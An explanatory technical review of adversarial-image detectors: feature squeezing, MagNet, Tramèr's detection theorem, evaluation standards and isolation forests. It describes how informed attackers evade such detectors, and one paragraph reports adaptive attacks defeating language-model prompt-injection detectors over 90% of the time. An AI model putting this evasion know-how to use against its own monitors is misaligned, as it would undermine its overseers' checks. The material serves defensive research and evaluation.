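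Squeezing does not change the model, so developers can combine it with adversarial training. Xu and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a model trained on attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3. When attacks changed pixels by up to 0.4, the model's accuracy fell to 14.84%. Rounding pixels to 1 bit raised it to 94.21%, while a model with rounding but no adversarial training reached 87.60%.

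### The score and the threshold

A classifier's output is a vector $g(x)$ with one probability per class. The detector computes this vector for the original image and for each squeezed copy, then adds up the absolute differences between the original's probabilities and each copy's. This sum is the $L_1$ distance. With squeezers $q_1, q_2, \dots$, the anomaly score is the largest of these distances:

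$$s(x) = \max_j \,\|g(x) - g(q_j(x))\|_1.$$

The score runs from 0, when squeezing leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged, to 2, when the classifier is completely certain of one class before squeezing and of another after it. Half the score is the share of probability that has moved between classes. Because the detector uses the maximum score across squeezers, one effective squeezer is enough, which helps when the defender doesn't know which attack to expect. The drawback is that legitimate images also get their score from the most destructive squeezer.

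The two invented examples below use three classes (cat, dog and frog) and the threshold of 1.1402 that Xu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. The first image is a cat that an attacker has altered so that the classifier labels it a dog. The second is an unaltered cat.

| | Altered cat | Distance | Unaltered cat | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.05, 0.92, 0.03) | | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | |
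| 5-bit rounding | (0.10, 0.86, 0.04) | 0.12 | (0.89, 0.08, 0.03) | 0.02 |
| Median | (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) | 1.64 | (0.72, 0.20, 0.08) | 0.36 |
| Non-local means | (0.50, 0.44, 0.06) | 0.96 | (0.84, 0.11, 0.05) | 0.12 |

For the median-filtered copy of the altered cat, the distance is 0.80 + 0.82 + 0.02 = 1.64. This is the largest of the three distances and exceeds the threshold, so the detector flags the image. The unaltered cat scores 0.36 and passes. Rounding barely changed the probabilities for the altered cat, and non-local means changed its label but didn't shift the probabilities enough to exceed the threshold.

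To set the threshold, the developer scores a set of legitimate images and picks a value that no more than 5% of them exceed. This step needs no adversarial images. The threshold varies greatly between datasets. The CIFAR-10 threshold allows 57% of the probability to move between classes, while the MNIST threshold is 0.0029, which allows only about 0.15%. Squeezing hardly affects the classifier's answers for legitimate MNIST digits, so even a tiny shift is suspicious.

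The detector takes little work to set up but adds computation for every input. With three squeezers, the classifier runs four times instead of once.

### Results against static attackers

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a separate classifier for each. They used FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, which succeed with any wrong label, and four attacks that target a chosen label: the three CW versions and JSMA, which repeatedly changes the most influential pixels. They ran each of these four twice, once targeting the next class in the list and once the class with the lowest predicted probability, making eleven attacks in total. They left out DeepFool on MNIST because its images were unrecognisable, and JSMA on ImageNet because the computer ran out of memory.

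Every attack started from the same 100 correctly classified images per dataset, a small number because some attacks are slow. One version of CW0 took 16 minutes per ImageNet photograph. The group added an equal number of legitimate images, set the threshold on a random half of the combined set and tested on the other half. All the attackers were static. The detection rates below count only attacks that fooled the classifier. In cells with two figures, the first is for attacks targeting the next class and the second for attacks targeting the least likely class.

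| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | – | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| CW∞ | 100% / 100% | 98.1% / 100% | 97.9% / 100% |
| CW2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 91.5% / 100% |
| CW0 | 91.1% / 93.8% | 98.1% / 100% | 98.2% / 100% |
| JSMA | 100% / 100% | 83.7% / 88.5% | – |
| **All attacks** | **98.15%** | **84.53%** | **85.94%** |
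| False positive rate | 3.98% | 4.93% | 8.33% |
| AUROC | 0.994 | 0.957 | 0.942 |

The MNIST detector combined 1-bit rounding with a 2×2 median filter. The other two detectors used 5-bit rounding, a 2×2 median filter and non-local means. On ImageNet the false positive rate was well above the 5% target, so the detection rate is not directly comparable with the others.

The average detection rates obscure weaker results on some attacks. Six of the eleven CIFAR-10 attacks are versions of Carlini and Wagner's, which the detector catches almost every time. Counting each of the seven methods once, instead of counting the targeted ones twice, lowers the CIFAR-10 average from about 85% to 77%. For the three attacks that accept any wrong label, the average is 51%.

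The choice of squeezers also makes the results slightly optimistic. Xu and colleagues set the thresholds without looking at attacks, but they tried several combinations of squeezers and kept the one that detected the most attacks, which a defender facing an unknown attack can't do.

The detector also caught 20% to 25% of the attempts that failed to fool the classifier. This is several times the false positive rate, which suggests that the detector can catch attackers while they are still searching. The CIFAR-10 figure is weak evidence, however, because fewer than 30 of the 1,100 attempts failed.

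### Why the simplest attacks are harder to catch

On CIFAR-10, the detector does worst against the fastest attack, FGSM, which takes 0.02 seconds per image. It almost always catches CW0, which takes six or seven minutes per image. This surprised Xu and colleagues, who suspect that FGSM and BIM make larger changes than the newer attacks and that the squeezers are better suited to small changes.

Their measurements only partly support this. FGSM did make larger changes to CIFAR-10 images than CW∞. But BIM made smaller changes than CW∞, both in the largest change to any pixel (0.008 compared with at least 0.012) and in $L_2$ distance (0.37 compared with at least 0.45), yet the detector caught only 55% of the BIM images and nearly all the CW∞ ones.

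How the attacks search may matter more. Carlini and Wagner's method looks for the smallest change that fools the model, so the result may depend on fine detail that squeezing easily destroys. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) suggested something similar in an earlier note on these attacks, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*. BIM keeps pushing the image in the harmful direction, even beyond the smallest change that works. Feinman and colleagues' variation signal performed poorly against repeated gradient attacks for a similar reason.

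A larger retest supports the idea that making bigger changes to an image helps the attacker avoid detection. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) used nearly the same squeezers and a false positive rate of about 5%, but ran most attacks on test sets of at least 10,000 images. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 8.7% of BIM images when the attack could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, and 0.3% when it could change them by up to 16. The second figure is far below the false positive rate, so the classifier's answers were more stable under squeezing for these attacked images than for ordinary photographs.

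The same happened with PGD under an $L_2$ cap. Doubling the cap from 0.25 to 0.5 reduced the detection rate from 74% to 45%. FGSM was an exception, with detection rates between 29% and 35% at every strength.

Across all the attacks that used full knowledge of the classifier, Aldahdooh and colleagues measured these average detection rates:

- 94.6% on MNIST
- 43.9% on CIFAR-10
- 35.1% on SVHN
- 28.6% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes

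The MNIST result is close to Xu and colleagues' figure, but the CIFAR-10 result is about half of theirs. Much of the gap comes from the mix of attacks, since the retest included many strong versions of BIM and PGD. The detector also did worse on the attacks that both groups used, catching 56% of CW∞ images and 39% of DeepFool images.

Confidence may explain part of this. Xu and colleagues tuned their attacks to make the classifier confident in the wrong answer, whereas Aldahdooh and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with its confidence setting at zero, so it could stop just past the decision boundary. Suppose the classifier gives such an image a probability of 0.52 for the wrong class and 0.48 for the right one, and squeezing restores the right class with a probability of 0.95. The score is 0.47 + 0.47 = 0.94, below the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, so the detector misses the attack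 even though squeezing corrected the classification. A defender could catch such images with a separate check that rejects low-confidence answers.

Squeezing also works poorly when the attack leaves no fine pattern to remove. One attack in the retest only rotated and shifted the image, and the detector caught 22% of the resulting CIFAR-10 images.

### How much fifty images per attack can establish

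Xu and colleagues used half of each set for calibration, so they tested each attack on about 50 images, or fewer when some attempts failed. Their published rates imply that on CIFAR-10 the detector caught 10 of 48 successful FGSM images and 22 of 40 successful BIM images. Treating these as random samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 34% for FGSM and 40% to 69% for BIM. The detector caught all 47 CW2 images aimed at the next class, but that result is also consistent with a true detection rate of 92%.

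These samples are big enough to show that FGSM is much harder to detect than CW2, but too small to settle finer comparisons. For example, the joint detector caught 10 FGSM images and the best single squeezer caught 9. Over all eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, the joint detector caught 459 of 543 images, while the median filter alone caught 454. The evidence for using several squeezers therefore comes mainly from the other datasets. Combining them raised the overall detection rate from 90.3% to 98.2% on MNIST and from 81.6% to 85.9% on ImageNet.

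Pooling the attacks adds less information than the totals suggest, because every attack started from the same 100 images. If some photographs have unusually stable labels, they affect the results for all eleven attacks. The intervals also cover only the sampling error from the choice of images. They do not account for a different classifier or stronger attack settings, which the retest shows can matter far more.

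In the 2017 note on Carlini and Wagner's attacks, Xu and colleagues used a larger sample of 1,000 starting images per dataset and a single squeezer, the 2×2 median filter. They tested the three versions of the attack, each with and without a chosen target label. Half of all the images were adversarial, and they reported that the detector correctly labeled 98.80% of images as adversarial or legitimate on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10.

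On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 95% of the attacks but also flagged 20.27% of the legitimate images, which is a serious problem. On MNIST, the false positive rate was only 1.73%. In this experiment, the group chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on a training set containing attacks, rather than fixing the false positive rate first.

Xu and colleagues blame the CIFAR-10 classifier, which labelled only 78.3% of the first 1,000 legitimate images correctly. Its predictions for many ordinary photographs were unstable, so squeezing could change them even without an attack. In later experiments with a classifier that was 94.84% accurate, the AUROC rose from 0.871 to 0.957, although the attacks and squeezers also differed. Feature squeezing is therefore likely to raise more false alarms when the model it protects is unreliable.

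### Comparison with MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017) proposed a similar detector, *MagNet*, that learns how to simplify images. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder learns only from normal images, it should rebuild them well and adversarial images badly.

*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes MagNet's two stages. The first rebuilds the image with an autoencoder and rejects it if the rebuilt version looks too different from the original or if the classifier's outputs for the two versions diverge too much. If the image passes, the second stage runs it through an autoencoder again, and the classifier labels the rebuilt version. The first stage is meant to stop large changes, and the second is meant to repair small ones.

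Xu and colleagues compared MagNet's detectors with their own on the same classifiers and attacks. They raised their thresholds so that both methods had the same false positive rate. The table gives the detection rates for successful attacks.

| Dataset | False positive rate | Feature squeezing | MagNet's detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40% | 78.75% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 61.88% | 50.46% |

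MagNet was clearly better on handwritten digits, and feature squeezing was better on photographs. The comparison leaves out MagNet's repair stage, which might have corrected some images that its detectors missed. But MagNet requires the defender to train an autoencoder for each dataset, while the squeezers are fixed operations that need no training.

The matched thresholds also show that cutting false positives on CIFAR-10 from 4.93% to 1.28% lowered feature squeezing's detection rate from 85% to 62%. In the earlier example of 100 attacks among 100,000 inputs, the stricter setting would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from under 2% to just under 5%.

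No detector has consistently done best in later comparisons. Aldahdooh and colleagues also tested MagNet's detectors alone. On SVHN, these caught 40% of attacks, compared with 35% for feature squeezing, and had about a tenth as many false positives. On CIFAR-10, they caught only 10% of attacks, but again had far fewer false positives.

In *KoALA*, Li and Shoukry (2025) tested feature squeezing and MagNet against attacks that could change each CIFAR-10 pixel by two brightness levels. Feature squeezing caught 100% of PGD images, 5% of FGSM images and 14% of Carlini and Wagner's. MagNet caught 0%, 55% and 72%. The FGSM result for feature squeezing fits the earlier evidence, but the other two don't. Xu and colleagues had caught nearly all of Carlini and Wagner's images and only about half of those from BIM, a close relative of PGD, at a similar strength. Because the rates vary this much, a detection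 rate from one set-up is a poor guide to another.

Feature squeezing still serves as a baseline for new detectors. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) included a version that uses only the 2×2 median filter, with a threshold that flags 20% of legitimate images. On CIFAR-10, it correctly distinguished adversarial from legitimate images 86.0% of the time for Carlini and Wagner's attack, 74.4% for PGD and 60.9% for FGSM. If half the images were adversarial, it caught only about 42% of the FGSM ones, even with this high false-positive rate.

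Their own detector also relies on rounding, but less predictably. It scales each pixel to a whole number, then moves it up or down to a neighbouring prime, depending on a secret bit. On a scale of 100, for example, a pixel value of 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then compares the image's neighbours among the rounded images with its neighbours in the classifier's hidden layer, and a second classifier labels the mismatch as adversarial or not.

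This method sorted more than 95% of images correctly for 12 of the 13 attacks in the main comparison. Its accuracy was 85.7% on the other attack, which blurs the image. The median filter's accuracy on that attack was 51.7%, barely better than guessing, probably because smoothing has little effect on an image that is already blurred.

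## How well does feature squeezing hold up when the attacker knows about it?

The detection rates for feature squeezing come from static attackers, who did nothing to control how far squeezing would shift the classifier's probabilities. An attacker who knows the detector has to meet two conditions at once:

$$\arg\max g(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \max_j \|g(x')-g(q_j(x'))\|_1 \leq \tau.$$

The first condition is an ordinary misclassification, and the second is a squeezing score at or below the threshold $\tau$. In the static tests on CIFAR-10, about 15% of successful attacks met the second condition by accident and so evaded the detector. That figure doesn't measure how many would meet it if the attacker tried. Static attackers can also improve their odds, as the larger retest showed. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, evaded the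 detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 just by strengthening standard attacks.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that resisting static attackers, who do not adapt to the defence, is a bare minimum and in no way suggests that a defence will survive further attacks. Carlini and Wagner included such attackers in their 2017 study only to show that some detectors failed even against them. They now regret not saying so, and ask researchers not to cite the study to justify testing defences only against static attackers.

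### The defenders' own test

In an independent evaluation, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues found that an informed attacker could defeat feature squeezing on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues then ran their own test but limited it to MNIST because they lacked a suitable implementation of the non-local means filter that their other two detectors use. Their attacker knew the classifier, the squeezers and the threshold, and started from the same 100 digits as the static attackers.

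The table gives the share of attempts that fooled the classifier and also escaped detection. The cap is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns are for a randomized squeezer, first against an attacker who ignores the randomness and then against one who accounts for it.

| Attacker's goal | No cap | Cap of 0.3 | Random squeezer, no cap | Random squeezer, attacker allows for it, no cap |
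|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 68% | 1% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| The next class | 44% | 0% | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| The least likely class | 24% | 0% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

Against static attackers, the same detector had caught 98% of successful attacks. The second condition makes the attacker's job harder. The search took about 20 seconds per digit, roughly 60 times as long as the attack it was based on, and it often failed. But a 20-second wait matters little to an attacker who needs only one image.

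He et al. had reported a 100% attack success rate, but Xu et al. measured 68%. Xu et al. attribute the difference to a better classifier and a threshold of 0.0029, about a hundred times stricter than He et al.'s.

### Which limit on the change is fair?

The attacker succeeds most of the time or almost never, depending on the column. Xu and colleagues argue for the capped figures. They point out that an attacker with no limit can always force any label, often by producing an image that people find unrecognisable or obviously suspicious. In the uncapped attacks that succeeded, the most altered pixel changed by an average of 0.79 to 0.89, depending on the attacker's goal. They set the cap at 0.3 because many other papers treat it as a reasonable limit for MNIST.

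Carlini and colleagues agree that the success rate of an unlimited attack is a poor measure, but they draw a different conclusion. An unlimited attack should always reach 100%, if only by turning the image into a real example of another class, so a lower figure means that the search was weak. By this reasoning, the 68% overstates the detector's robustness, and evaluations should instead report the size of the change that the attacker needed.

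The size of that change depends on how it is measured. In the any-wrong-label test, the successful images differed from the originals by an average Euclidean distance of 2.80. Turning eight black pixels white gives almost the same distance, 2.83. The 0.3 cap on each pixel's change forbids this, yet it allows an attacker to shift all 784 pixels by 0.3, which gives a much larger distance of 8.4.

He and colleagues needed an average change of 4.76 on MNIST, measured in Euclidean distance, and called it "still very small". That seems generous, because Carlini and colleagues note that the median distance from a digit to the most similar digit with a different label is less than 9, so 4.76 is more than half that distance. The case against the detector is much stronger on CIFAR-10, where the average change was only 0.60.

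The 1% figure may also understate what an attacker can achieve. Xu and colleagues adapted an attack designed to keep the Euclidean distance small, then clipped its changes to fit the cap of 0.3. This search rarely succeeds within the cap, but one designed for it might succeed more often. Carlini and colleagues say that defenders should state the limit in advance, and that an image outside it may be informative but doesn't break the defence.

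### Does randomness help?

A defender can make the squeezer unpredictable. Xu and colleagues drew the cut-off for rounding pixels from a normal distribution centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.0625, so it usually fell between about 0.44 and 0.56, instead of fixing it at 0.5. The attacker's success rate fell sharply, but regained much of that loss once the attacker accounted for the randomness. When targeting the least likely class, the adapted attack succeeded 28.5% of the time, slightly more than the 24% against the fixed squeezer. It did need larger changes to the images. When any wrong label counted as success, their average Euclidean distance rose from 2.80 to 3.63.

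Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, studied a related design on the same classifiers and images. They add a small random number to every pixel before squeezing, then classify the squeezed image without a detection step. Squeezing with this noise worked better than plain squeezing against attackers unaware of the defence. Fully informed attackers defeated this defence and two other randomised ones, although more randomness forced them to search longer or make larger changes to the image. Sharad and colleagues suggest this may be enough protection where the attacker has to work in real time.

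Randomness also lets an attacker succeed by submitting the same image repeatedly, a problem that *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls the "Nag Factor". If a random defence handles an image correctly with probability $p$ on each try, all $N$ of the attacker's tries fail with probability $p^N$. With $p = 0.9$ and ten tries, that probability is about 0.35, so the attacker gets through at least once about 65% of the time. Resubmitting an image doesn't help against a fixed defence, because it gives the same answer every time.

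This argument assumes that trying is cheap and safe, which is less true when a detector can catch failed attempts.

Lucas and colleagues also replaced the random noise in three published defences with fixed noise. Two stayed about as robust as before. In the third, accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67%, but rotating through three noise patterns restored it. Most of the protection had come from how the defences processed the noisy image rather than from the noise being unpredictable.

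### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

These experiments leave open whether a better squeezer, or some other detector, could withstand every informed attacker. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a detector robust up to distance $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that is robust up to $\epsilon/2$ and needs no detection step. Such a detector would therefore also be a breakthrough in robust classification.

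A detector is robust on an image $x$ if it accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every other image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The classifier cannot reject images, so it must correctly label every image within its smaller radius.

Suppose the new classifier receives an image $\hat x$, which an attacker has moved by at most $\epsilon/2$ from an original $x$.

1. It runs the detector on $\hat x$. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier outputs the detector's label.
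2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the label of that image.
3. If it finds none, it guesses.

When the detector is robust on $x$, the classifier never has to guess, because $x$ lies within the search area and the detector accepts it. The search may stop at another image $x'$ first, but $x'$ is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $\hat x$, which is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $x$. So $x'$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, where any label the detector gives is correct.

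Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust up to $\epsilon$. The detector rejects any image within $\epsilon/2$ of another that the classifier labels differently, so it also rejects ordinary images on which the classifier is not robust.

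The search in step 2 is the difficult part. For a CIFAR-10 image with a radius of four brightness levels, each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine settings, which gives up to about $10^{2931}$ images. That is too many to check, and no known shortcut is guaranteed to work.

### Reading a strong detection claim

Tramèr proposes the theorem as a plausibility check. For example, a claim that a detector has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of eight brightness levels implies that a classifier can reach 90% accuracy against changes of four levels. The best known classifier at the time reached about 79%. Either the detector's inventors have made a major discovery in robust classification, or their attacks were too weak.

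The implied classifier is impractical, but Tramèr argues that its existence would still be surprising, because nobody knows how to turn extra computing time into robustness. The evidence suggests that robustness is limited by a lack of data, and the construction needs no more data than the original detector did.

To apply the check to published work, Tramèr estimated each detector's robust accuracy as at least

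$$1 - (\text{false positive rate} + \text{missed attacks} + \text{ordinary classification errors}).$$

Of 14 detectors, 12 implied a classifier better than any then known. The table shows those already familiar from earlier sections.

| Detector | Dataset | Claimed distance $\epsilon$ | Implied accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ | Best known classifier at $\epsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (LID) | MNIST | $L_2$, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
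| Raghuram and colleagues (JTLA) | MNIST | $L_2$, 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| Raghuram and colleagues (JTLA) | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Feinman and colleagues (density) | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis) | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Xu and colleagues (feature squeezing) | ImageNet | $L_2$, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

Most of these claims rest on static attacks, which Tramèr treats as stand-ins for the worst case. JTLA is more instructive because Raghuram and colleagues built an attack aimed at their detector. On MNIST they allowed changes up to a distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that much freedom could replace one digit with another, so if the detector still appears to work, the attack was too weak.

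The feature squeezing row is less clear-cut. On ImageNet, the published detector had a false positive rate of 8.33% and missed 14.06% of attacks, and Sharad and colleagues give the classifier's accuracy as 68.36%. Those figures imply an accuracy of 46% or more, which would not be a record. Tramèr's 67% must be based on other figures, perhaps a more lenient measure of accuracy.

The theorem allows detectors a modest advantage, since a detector may handle changes twice as large as a classifier can, and it does not prove that any particular detector fails. Defences with mathematical guarantees seem to follow this pattern. On CIFAR-10, one classifier was guaranteed 39% accuracy against changes of four brightness levels, and a separately designed detector was guaranteed 37% against changes of eight.

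The proof also requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two inputs is never greater than the total distance through a third. The usual measure for a sticker placed on an image, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not satisfy this. The theorem also does not cover a harmful prompt with no legitimate original, because there is nothing to measure its distance from.

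The theorem assumes a detector that stays fixed while the attacker works, so another way around the result is to let the defender adapt too. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) let the defender retrain on the incoming images, without their labels, before answering. Combined with an option to reject inputs, this defense reached a robust accuracy of 73.9% on CIFAR-10 against changes of eight brightness levels, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier method. Larger gains are possible under their theory, but it does not guarantee that the defender will find a suitable model.

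### What counts as an adequate test

Current standards build on the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues. Its starting point is an old rule of cryptography, that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as freshly drawn random numbers, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. The checklist also asks for a curve showing how the rejection threshold affects accuracy on legitimate inputs, and it includes several tests of the attack itself:

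- Success should rise as the attacker gets more room, and should eventually reach 100%.
- Doubling the length of the search should not improve the result. If it does, the search stopped too early.
- An attack with full knowledge should beat one with less.
- For each image, the defence should count as broken if any of the attacks works, since averaging over attacks hides the worst case.

The test by Xu and colleagues meets part of this standard. Their attacker knew the whole detector, and they reported its success rate over a range of caps on perturbation size. But they adapted only one attack, it succeeded less than 100% of the time with no cap, and they did not test the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet detectors against informed attackers.

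Some later defences have been evaluated less thoroughly. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines a published defence called Sabre, whose evaluation included no adaptive attack. In that evaluation, a 100-step attack did less damage than a one-step attack, a sign that the longer attack was not working properly. Correcting one line of code was enough to break the defence.

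In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that developers of language-model defences also often test them on a fixed list of known attacks. They re-tested 12 defences with attackers who adapted to each one and had ample computing power. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the new rates were above 90% for most. Four of the 12 were prompt-injection detectors. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% of the time against the fourth.

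On a subset of the defences, the automated attacks succeeded in 69% of cases, while human testers, working as a group, succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues therefore want evaluations to include skilled people who know the defence. They also warn against relying on another model to judge whether an attack worked, since attacks can fool that model too. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

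Late-2026 papers on image detectors treat adaptive testing as a requirement. In its final evaluation, *GraphRectify* (2026) uses attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. *Learning to Verify* (2026) calls for attacking each detector directly, checking that the altered images stay within the stated limit, and reporting how often the attacks fool the classifier, so that a detector does not appear strong only because the attack was weak.

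Article 15 of the EU's AI Act calls for robustness in high-risk systems and names adversarial examples. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, points out that the article prescribes no method of evaluation and warns that the same model can look robust under one testing procedure and vulnerable under another.

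## How does an isolation forest flag an adversarial image?

An isolation forest splits a dataset at random and flags the points that end up alone after only a few splits. Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced it in 2008 as a general outlier detector for lists of numbers. When it is used on images, how well it works depends largely on which numbers the defender chooses to compute from each image. One of the more successful versions includes a squeezing signal among them.

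### Cutting at random

If five points lie on a line at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, a random cut between 1 and 20 has a 16/19 (84%) chance of falling between 4 and 20, which leaves the point at 20 alone. The point at 2 needs a cut on each side. If a program keeps cutting until every point is alone, isolating the point at 20 takes 1.2 cuts on average, compared with 3.4 for the point at 2.

Real data have many features, and the program builds many trees of cuts:

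1. Draw a small random subsample of the data, typically 256 points.
2. Pick one feature at random, then a random value between the smallest and largest that the subsample has for that feature. Points below the value go to the left branch and the others to the right.
3. Repeat step 2 within each branch until every point is alone or the tree reaches its height limit. The limit is the base-2 logarithm of the subsample size, rounded up, which is 8 for 256 points.
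4. Build more trees in the same way, each from a new subsample. A forest often has 100.
5. To score a new point, send it down every tree and count the cuts along its path. If it ends in a group of $m$ training points that the height limit left together, add the average number of further cuts that would separate such a group.

The height limit saves computation, since only short paths indicate an anomaly. Scoring a point takes at most eight comparisons per tree. A forest also computes no distances, whereas kernel density and LID need the distances from a new image to many others.

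### From path length to score

A path of six cuts is short in a large tree and long in a small one, so the program divides by the average path length for the subsample size $n$:

$$s(x) = 2^{-E(h(x))/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2H(n-1) - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the path length of $x$ in one tree, $E(h(x))$ is its mean over all trees, and $H(k)$ is the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$, which is about $\ln k + 0.5772$. The formula for $c(n)$ comes from binary search trees, which store sorted data and have the same structure as isolation trees. It gives the average number of steps in a search for a value that the tree does not contain.

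For $n = 256$, $H(255)$ is about 6.12, so $c$ is about 10.24. A mean path of 5 gives a score of $2^{-5/10.24}$, or about 0.71, and a mean path of 12 gives about 0.44. A point with an exactly average path scores 0.5. The highest possible score is 0.93, for a point that the first cut isolates in every tree.

A mean path can be 12 despite the height limit of 8 because step 5 adds a correction. If a point reaches the limit together with ten training points, the program adds $c(10)$, about 3.7, for a total of 11.7.

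### Few and different

The method assumes that anomalies are "few and different", meaning that they are rare and have unusual values. Unusual points are harder to isolate when they are not rare. If we add a second outlier at 21 to the line of five points, the first cut usually leaves the two outliers together, and isolating the point at 20 takes an average of 2.2 cuts instead of 1.2. A large, tight cluster of anomalies can take as many cuts to break up as a cluster of normal points. An attacker could therefore hide adversarial images from a forest that learns from live traffic by submitting hundreds of similar ones.

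Small subsamples reduce the problem. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are near-identical attacks, a subsample of 256 contains only two or three of them on average.

Fitting the forest only on legitimate images avoids clusters of attacks in the training data, but it also confines all the cuts to the range of legitimate values. A point far outside that range therefore follows the same path as the training points at the edge. With a single feature, an attack can't score higher than the most extreme legitimate image in the training data, however far away it lies. *Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018) reports a similar effect on two-dimensional data, where the average score stopped rising far from the centre.

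### Other ways to cut

Each cut uses one feature, so in two dimensions every cut is horizontal or vertical. Hariri and colleagues showed that this distorts the scores. For a round cluster centred on the origin, most cuts pass close to zero on one axis or the other, but each continues into the empty space beyond the cluster. A point at (4, 0) therefore takes many more cuts to isolate than a point at (3, 3) and gets a lower anomaly score, though both are clearly outliers. With clusters at (0, 10) and (10, 0), the bands of cuts also cross at (0, 0) and (10, 10), creating "ghost" clusters of low scores where there are no data.

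The extended isolation forest of Hariri and colleagues cuts in random directions instead. It draws a random direction $\vec n$ and a random point $\vec p$ within the range of the data, and sends $\vec x$ to the left if $(\vec x - \vec p)\cdot\vec n \leq 0$. In a test with 2,000 normal points and 200 anomalies, this raised the AUROC from 0.92 to nearly 1 for one cluster, from 0.87 to nearly 1 for two clusters, and from 0.81 to 0.92 for points along a wave. The extended forest took about as long to run as the original. Hariri and colleagues expect the original to do better when the data vary mostly along one feature.

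Straight cuts in any direction are still poor at isolating an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection*, first pass the data through a set of untrained neural networks with random weights, about 50 in the recommended setting. Each network distorts the space differently, so a straight cut through its outputs is a curved cut through the original data. The anomaly may be easy to isolate in only some of these distorted spaces, but that still shortens its average path. The score also accounts for the point's distance from each cut, since a cut through a crowded region usually passes close to the points there.

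Xu, Pang and colleagues found that their method clearly improved on earlier isolation forests for tables, graphs and time series, but they did not test it on images. *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (2025) applies the method to traffic situations that are rare but not adversarial.

Isolation by nearest neighbours replaces the cuts with balls. Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*, describe how it works. Around each point $c$ of a subsample, the program draws a ball that reaches to the nearest other point $\eta_c$, so its radius $\tau(c)$ is large where data are sparse. For a new point $x$, it takes the smallest ball that contains $x$ and computes

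$$I(x) = 1 - \frac{\tau(\eta_c)}{\tau(c)}.$$

If the ball has radius 4 and the neighbour's own ball has radius 1, the score is 0.75. If both have radius 4, the score is 0, because the whole neighbourhood is equally sparse. A point outside every ball scores 1. The final score is the average over many subsamples. Because the score is relative to the neighbourhood, this variant can detect a point that is unusual only compared with its neighbours. Xu, Pang and colleagues object that such methods depend on the choice of distance measure and assume that anomalies lie far from other points, an assumption that fails when anomalies form clusters.

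### Choosing numbers that describe an image

Raw pixels are a poor input for an isolation forest because a slightly altered image follows the same path as the original in nearly every tree. If an attack shifts a pixel by one brightness level out of 256, a random cut across that pixel's full range has about a 0.4% chance of falling between the old value and the new one. Over a path of eight cuts, the chance is about 3%, or somewhat more because earlier cuts narrow the ranges.

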